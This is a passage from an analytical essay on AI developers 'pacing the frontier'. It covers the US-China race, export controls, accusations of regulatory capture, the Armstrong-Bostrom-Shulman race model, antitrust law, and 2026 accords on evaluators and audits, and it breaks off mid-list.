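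The objection combines two fears. The first is that an authoritarian government would use the most powerful AI to dominate other countries, however safe the technology was. The second is that a less careful developer would be more likely to lose control of it. To weigh the second fear, suppose an American developer's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now and a 3 percent chance after a year of safety work. If the developer waits, there is a probability q that a Chinese rival will overtake it during that year and launch a model with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk after waiting is then 3 percent × (1 − q) + 10 percent × q, which is less than 5 percent if q is below about 29 percent. If the rival's model were only as dangerous as the American one is now, waiting would reduce the risk unless the rival was certain to overtake.

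This part of the argument needs evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, but people who make it often take that for granted. At least one Chinese developer has deliberately weakened a model to limit its misuse. The fear of an authoritarian government would remain even if all developers were equally careful.

Amodei accepts the objection but draws a different conclusion. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of their rivals in authoritarian countries, above all China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would overtake American ones and create a serious national security risk.

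The present American lead leaves little room to slow down. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. If the lead is six months and American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers keep their usual pace, the lead will be gone after a year. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is therefore more than the present lead allows, unless China slows down too or the lead grows.

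Amodei wants to lengthen it with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Under his September plan, the controls would apply to companies and countries that did not agree to put safety first. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 argues that democracies' greatest advantage is in computing power. Tarun Chhabra (2025), also of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In early 2025, Amodei argued that the success of DeepSeek's models made the controls "even more existentially important", in a passage that ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview.

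Some evidence suggests that the controls hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* also reports that he said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. The controls may have kept the gap from closing, but it is still too small to allow a slowdown of a year or two.

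Chinese developers' progress may also depend partly on American releases. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese developers are catching up through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic offers this as a reason for tighter controls. But if the complaint is right, American developers that released stronger models later would give their rivals less to copy, and might lose less of their lead than the half-speed example suggests. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much less.

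The controls also make diplomacy harder. Amodei hopes China will eventually join a global agreement, but he is asking Washington to hold it back in the meantime. Chinese state media responded by attributing his proposals to commercial interests, and People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) cites an expert who called them "hostile" and "groundless". Washington may not keep the controls tight, either. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy in December as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the rules strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

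### Who gains from a slowdown

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry instead of the public. Andreessen named it as an enemy in 2023. On the night of September 12, 2026, hours after the developers endorsed pacing, the investor David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, accused them of attempting it. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick to influence the coming elections.

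Sacks also said that nobody should pretend the companies' motives were altruistic, and that if they thought superintelligence was too dangerous, they could simply agree not to build it. *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026), a Korean article that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes what the companies might gain from slowing down. They could spend less on training while still earning money from existing models, which would appeal to investors before a stock market listing. Large companies could also shape safety standards that startups couldn't afford to meet. Altman cited safety work as his reason for delaying OpenAI's listing, but the *New York Times* had reported in June that the company was considering a delay because of its valuation.

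EconoTimes adds that a voluntary slowdown might prevent stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and that limits on chip exports would hinder Chinese competitors. It also suggests that a safety pause could give the companies an excuse if their models stopped improving. Models kept improving quickly that autumn, which counts against this suggestion.

The other motives are plausible, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. A fire extinguisher salesman profits from warnings about fire, but fire is still a real danger. A financial interest in a warning is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share that interest, such as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Andreessen has a financial interest on the other side, because his firm invests in AI startups that would have to pay to comply with strict rules or would lose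 customers because of them.

A better test of regulatory capture is who would bear the cost of a particular rule. Requiring every AI company to employ a large safety staff would hurt a startup much more than it would Google. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at frontier companies, so the burden would at first fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals, though it could still discourage a startup that hoped to join them. The export controls he wants are more open to the charge of regulatory capture, because they would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not the American companies slowed down.

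Sacks's demand for action had some merit. Four days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026) pointed out that no company had named an upcoming model that it would delay because of the new policy. But a company could refuse to slow down unilaterally and still be sincere. In an assurance game, a developer that prefers mutual restraint will still race if it expects its rivals to race. Sacks had also argued that same Saturday that a slowdown would let China catch up, so by his own reasoning, a company that accepted his dare would have harmed the United States.

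## The argument that competition leaves no developer free to slow down

Many people inside the AI companies reject the assumption behind Sacks's dare that a company can slow down whenever it likes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Yet Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race by themselves, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

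The strong form of the argument is that even developers who want to hold back cannot, because a rival takes whatever they give up. People who make this argument may mean that restraint is futile because someone else will build the technology anyway, that it is ruinous because a company that holds back loses funding, staff and customers, or that it is self-defeating because careful developers lose influence to careless ones. These claims often appear together, but they depend on different facts, so one can be true while the others are false.

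### Futile, ruinous or self-defeating

In January 2026, eight months before he called for pacing, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI, data plus raw computing power, is so simple that its invention was probably inevitable once people had transistors. He argued that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same argument about countries. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

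If the leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for good, it still delays the next generation of models by four months. Governments and other companies could use that time to prepare. But the rival has no reason to spend it on extra safety work, so its model may be just as dangerous.

The argument holds that restraint would ruin the company that practices it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) warns that a laboratory that slows alone risks "commercial, strategic and technological defeat". Customers could switch to a better model, which would reduce revenue and lead investors to put their money elsewhere. The company would then be unable to afford the chips and researchers it needs to catch up. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) describes each laboratory as pushing hard to attract the huge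 investment it needs to stay ahead.

Large spending commitments make it riskier for a developer to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares. By his count, the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power. Anthropic must earn or raise most of the difference, which would be hard if its models fell behind. He also reads the document to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to emphasize risks, so the document may overstate the danger. Anthropic also chose to make these commitments, so competition is not the only limit on its freedom to slow down.

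Racing can also cause a company to lose staff. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

A company can hold back even if doing so would put it out of business. Its owners would hate this, but it might still be the right thing to do if it prevented a catastrophe. Anyone arguing that the company has no worthwhile choice therefore also has to show that restraint is futile, meaning that the company's sacrifice would achieve nothing.

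Anthropic has argued that restraint by one developer could even make things worse. In February 2026, it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to limit catastrophic risks from its models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic warned that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the company that had paused would find it harder to study how to make AI safe. The policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

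Part of this argument is plausible. If the most capable models are the best ones for studying deception and other dangers, as Amodei believes, a company without such models will learn less about them. It may also have less say in the safety standards that governments and other companies write. But the argument only works for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe this about itself. If two equally careful companies each think the other is reckless, both will race to keep the other from winning.

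The claims that restraint is futile and that it is self-defeating are also harder to reconcile than they seem. If it makes no difference who builds the technology, the world loses nothing when a careful developer drops out. If it makes a large difference, a careful developer's decisions matter, and it has to weigh the safety gained by slowing down against the influence lost. A developer can't reasonably argue both that its restraint would change nothing and that it would make things much worse, though it could consistently argue that the technology would arrive at the same time but in more dangerous hands.

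Companies that can't slow down alone should welcome rules that also bind their rivals. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for an international framework of this kind. But New York State Assembly member Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, as Axios reported. An audit is not a slowdown, and a company may have good objections to a particular bill. Still, the fear of being the only one to slow down doesn't easily explain opposition to rules that would apply to everyone.

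### Traps that nobody wants

Some people call this kind of trap "Moloch", after the blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander wanted to explain how a society can keep doing something that all its members hate. He took the name of the ancient god from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until food is scarce. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and they survive slightly more often than the others. After enough generations, no rat makes art, but the rats are as hungry as they were before any gave it up, because the population has grown to match the food supply. Alexander sees the same pattern in factories. An owner who would like to pay higher wages can't if rivals with lower costs would then drive him out of business.

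In AI, safety testing plays the role of the art. Companies that test less release their models sooner and attract more money, so they grow while the others shrink. This supports the impossibility claim in a way that the payoff table for two developers does not, since the table lets a developer with unusual values choose to hold back. In Alexander's story, companies that make that choice disappear and others take their place.

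Alexander also asks why competition hasn't already destroyed everything people value, and he gives four reasons. Sometimes there are resources to spare, as when the rats first reach the island. Sometimes physical limits restrain competition, since even a cruel employer must let workers sleep. Companies have to please their customers, and politicians have to please their voters. And people can coordinate, usually through laws or social pressure. Alexander feared that technology would weaken the first three protections.

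All four could apply to AI developers. A company with a large income from other products, such as Google, has money to spare. A shortage of chips limits how fast any developer can go. Customers avoid models that make obvious mistakes, though this protects them only from problems they can see. Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes coffee drinkers ill. The growers would keep their customers as long as nobody knew about the pesticide. Similarly, customers will notice if a model writes faulty code, but not if it would help a stranger build a weapon.

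The Nintil blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that niceness could win if they were only 95 percent selfish. That is a fair point about factory owners and wages. It may apply less to AI, because some people are racing for unselfish reasons. Someone who believes that a rival's victory would bring tyranny may race harder than someone who only wants to get rich.

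The "collective fatalism" that Martin found in the industry differs from Alexander's argument about traps, which depend on competition and would disappear if the competitors could agree. A fatalist expects the invention to come even without a race, but it could come next year or in thirty years. Fatalism is therefore a reason to doubt that people can give up a technology forever, as Joy wanted, but not that they can delay it.

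### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea of an AI race into a mathematical model. Armstrong and colleagues later published it in the journal *AI and Society*. It works like this:

1. Several teams, n in all, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
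3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e.

The number e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

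Suppose two teams, A and B, compete with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and its AI always works, so each has a 50 percent chance of success. If A then cuts its safety to 0.9, its score rises by 0.1 and its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent. Its AI now works only 90 percent of the time, but its overall chance of success rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 53.6 percent. A therefore gains by cutting safety, and B has the same reason to do so.

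Once both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, neither gains by cutting further. Each then has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent chance of success. If A went down to 0.4, it would win 59.5 percent of the time, but its chance of success would fall to 23.8 percent. If it went up to 0.6, it would win only 40.5 percent of the time and succeed 24.3 percent of the time. Both teams choosing 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. The probability of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team is half as likely to succeed as when both were completely safe.

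In general, when no team knows anyone's skill, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

In the same example, if A returns to complete safety while B stays at 0.5, A wins only 12.5 percent of the time. Its chance of success falls by half, but the probability of disaster falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. This is a large sacrifice for a small reduction in danger, much as the impossibility claim would lead one to expect.

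The result is very different if B sees A bind itself to complete safety before B chooses, a case that Armstrong and colleagues don't consider. B no longer has to keep up with a careless rival, so its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The probability of disaster falls to about 12 percent, and A's chance of success is 33 percent, up from 25 percent when both were racing. But A must be unable to go back on its commitment, because once B has chosen 0.82, A would gain by cutting its own safety. So even in this model, whether one team's restraint is futile depends on whether its rival can see, believe and respond to it.

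### More rivals, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
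| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. A safety cut hurts a team only if it wins, and a team with four rivals probably won't win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. But adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

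In the model, stronger enmity between teams always raises the risk of disaster. Two teams that don't know their skills choose complete safety if each thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own, but accept a 50 percent risk of disaster if each thinks a rival's success is worth nothing. The model therefore predicts that if the way people talk about rivals convinces American developers that Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe, they will take more risks, even if their own chance of winning stays the same.

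Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that discovers it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and this forces stronger teams to cut theirs too. When everyone's skill is public, the size of the leading team's lead limits how careful it can be. If it is 0.2 ahead of the second team and e is 1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the chance would be 40 percent.

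This doesn't mean that developers should keep outside evaluators away. The information in the model is about how good each team is at building AI, whereas the evaluators in Amodei's plan would report on how safely a company builds it. The commitment example suggests that seeing a rival's precautions can reduce the danger. But the same evaluators might also learn how capable a company's unreleased AI systems are, and the model gives a reason not to share that with competitors.

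Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by building trust between teams, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and choosing kinds of AI for which skimping on safety brings little advantage. Nobody has measured e or µ for real companies, and different values change the results completely, so the paper's percentages are not forecasts. Researchers have since built more realistic models and run experiments with people. The 2013 paper is still useful because it shows that well-informed teams can rationally accept a high risk of disaster even though they all want to avoid one.

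### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe AI.

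If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts expected competition to do about as much harm as anything else on the list. They gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for cyberattacks and weapons. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

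With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competition fell by more than half, to about 7 percent, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for cyberattacks and weapons fell by less than half, to 12 percent each. The experts apparently thought that people could reduce the risk from competition. But these efforts included action by governments, so the estimate doesn't imply that one developer could safely slow down alone.

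The exact percentages deserve little weight. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who study a risk may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts also answered before the events of summer 2026, which might have changed their estimates.

Saeri and colleagues interpret the race as a collective action problem. A developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society. Several surveyed experts named race pressures and the advantage of being first as causes of the most severe risks. Their answers support the view that competition discourages restraint, but the survey did not include a question about whether competition makes restraint impossible.

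### What has to be true

The claim that no developer can slow down depends on several assumptions about the AI business, including that the first developer to finish gets most of the benefits. In the 2013 model, a team that finishes a day after the winner gets no more than the team that finishes last. *AI race*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model fits any technology whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. If several companies can sell similar AI systems at a profit, one that releases its system three months late may lose three months of sales but stay in business.

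Another assumption is that precautions slow a developer down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract each team's safety from its skill, so every precaution makes that team less likely to win. Some precautions, such as another month of tests before a release, clearly work this way. Others might make a model more reliable and easier to sell. A developer would have a commercial reason to take those whatever its rivals did, and competition could then increase safety.

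The claim also requires that the harm from racing falls mostly on other people. The experts in the Delphi study rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. But a disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too, and a smaller one could bankrupt the company that caused it. A developer has more reason to hold back, even while its rivals race, when it expects to suffer more of the harm itself.

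## The argument that developers can slow down together

Many people who think no company can slow down alone believe that all the companies could slow down together. A developer has much less to lose by slowing down if its rivals do too and it can check that they have.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2, when the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about it, 1,324 had signed. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

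Employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary.

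This caution allowed people to sign even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signers had given up too much to make this possible. He compared them to engineers who know their bridge may well collapse and announce that it "could help create dramatically better commutes".

Support for the letter varied between companies. One count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX was conspicuously missing. In an assurance game, a developer holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same, so it matters that senior people at several rivals publicly said they wanted the option. But signing was easy, because the letter did not commit their employers to anything.

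### September 12

In July, OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". That month, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. On September 12, the heads of all four leading American developers went further, within nine hours of one another.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. He proposed a three-step plan and committed Anthropic to the first step, letting in outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. About an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the post in which he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added that "we will do the same". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the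 essay pointed in the correct direction but that "the details need working through", according to Berkowitz.

Two of the four companies made a specific promise, and it was about inspection. None of the four said how much it would slow down or when. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) observes that Musk gave up nothing by saying his three words. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he announced his own AI company less than four months later.

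On September 14, Trump dismissed the whole idea as a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This was a serious setback for Amodei's plan, most of which depends on governments.

### What Amodei's three steps would change

The embedded evaluators in the first step would check whether each company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

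Inspection can change a developer's choice if it exposes cheating fast enough. In the prisoner's dilemma shown in the payoff table, if payoffs build up evenly over a year, developers A and B each get 3 when both hold back. If B secretly races, it earns at a yearly rate of 4 until A finds out and starts racing too, and at a rate of 2 after that. B gains from cheating only if the secret lasts more than half the year. If evaluators expose it after a month, B ends up with about 2.2, less than the 3 it would have earned by keeping its word.

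This works only if the evaluators can tell A or the public what they find, and if B's month of secret racing brings no lasting advantage. If AI models are speeding up research, B might keep the lead it gained, and inspectors would have to catch the racing sooner.

The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of what Amodei calls "unchecked AI progress". Suppose the leading American developer is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of the nearest Chinese one. It can spend one extra month on safety before losing first place if it slows down alone, and six if all the American companies slow down by the same amount. Amodei argues that developers could then do the safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

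*Coordinated Pausing* had earlier made a similar proposal, that developers pause together when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought a laboratory should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such a pause starts only after a test finds something, so it depends on good tests. A limit on the rate of progress would also protect against dangers that the tests miss, but it would slow developers down even when there was no danger.

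Amodei's last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. If it succeeded, Chinese competition would no longer limit how long American developers could take. It is the hardest step to verify, since China and the United States would each have to let foreigners check what their companies were doing. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help both countries respond to an accident but wouldn't limit what either one builds.

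### What competitors may agree on

Geoff Penington, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed the July letter, warned that a coordinated slowdown would run into antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Two carmakers that shared crash-test data would probably pass. If they agreed not to sell a faster engine for a year, they would be much more likely to break the law, because their customers would lose a product that competition would have given them.

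Such an agreement may be illegal even if the developers have a good motive. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and held that nobody can justify an agreement under the rule of reason by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for pacing is close to the society's, since its supporters believe that competition makes AI developers careless.

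On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of harming paying subscribers by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

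Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Their case makes coordinated restraint more difficult, because developers have to make visible commitments to reassure their rivals, and that visibility makes it easier for a plaintiff to prove an agreement.

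Some cooperation needs little or no new legal permission. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company can also legally slow down by itself, and a rival that notices can follow, because American courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as an agreement. Conditional restraint can therefore be legal where an explicit pact would not be. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for a law that would slow them all down.

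An explicit agreement on how fast to improve models carries the greatest legal risk. By October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse".

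Antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also mostly opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many still wanted the government to offer guidance, for instance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Such a letter would protect companies only partially, because consumers could still sue, as they did in the September case. Congress could protect the companies fully by granting an exemption, or make an agreement unnecessary by imposing the limit itself.

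### The race to the top

Competition might also spread restraint without any agreement. Anthropic's founders hoped to start a "race to the top", which Amodei (2026) explains most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Detailed reports on the risks help the public judge the whole industry. Good practices also attract employees, which pressures rivals to match those practices.

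Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he gave the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, and rivals followed with their own versions within months.

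The race to the top can probably spread safety tests and written policies, but it is less likely to make anyone slow down much. Suppose a new safety test costs a company $20 million a year, but helps it hire researchers it would otherwise have to pay $30 million more to attract. Its rivals then have a selfish reason to copy the test. But delaying a new model by six months might cost billions, and few companies would pay that much to attract researchers.

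Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this might be worth it if the safety standards at the "top" were high enough, but it isn't, because he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He also argues that Amodei's own footnote weakens the case for racing, since a company that can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place has less need to lead. A smaller worry is that job candidates may praise a practice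 because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

Whether the strategy has done more good than harm depends on how much Anthropic has sped up AI and how much it has improved its rivals' safety. Amodei says his company's record validates the approach, but he gives no estimate of either. The recruiting stories show that rivals respond to pressure, but not that the response was large enough to make up for a faster race.

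### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the companies design the remedy. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's stock market listing.

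Karpf focuses on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and heavily fines banks that break the rules. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as Anthropic's own staff earn, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, in which the accounting firm approved the energy company's books until a fraud scandal destroyed both.

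Karpf overstates the case when he says this sort of monitoring doesn't work without government force. If evaluators inside OpenAI report that it has broken a joint commitment, Anthropic can respond by speeding up again, and that threat gives OpenAI a reason to comply. But rivals punish each other only for breaking rules they have agreed on. If they would all prefer weaker rules, none has a reason to object, and the evaluators would find every company complying fully with rules too weak to protect anyone. Only someone with power over the whole industry can stop the companies from settling on such weak rules.

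A law could deal with most of Karpf's objections by making access for evaluators compulsory, fining companies that obstruct them, and funding them through a levy on the industry. The United States already funds much of its bank supervision this way. But legal powers don't guarantee good supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had seen some of the bank's problems and failed to make it fix them quickly enough.

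### What the Accord and the Paris Call require

The first national response was a voluntary accord rather than a law. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence." The companies promised four layers of controls on frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord is intended to be only morally binding, and it leaves room for Congress to legislate later.

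The government has since set deadlines. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Auditors might eventually do some of the checking that a coordinated slowdown would need, but the accord is not an agreement to slow down.

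The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader but even looser. Six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A developer could keep every promise in both documents without slowing the training of its next model.

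### Putting limits into law

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published new proposals on November 30. In his second essay, Amodei asked for American legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models. California already requires some of this.
2. They would have to test their models and submit to audits.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already begun to do voluntarily.
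4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
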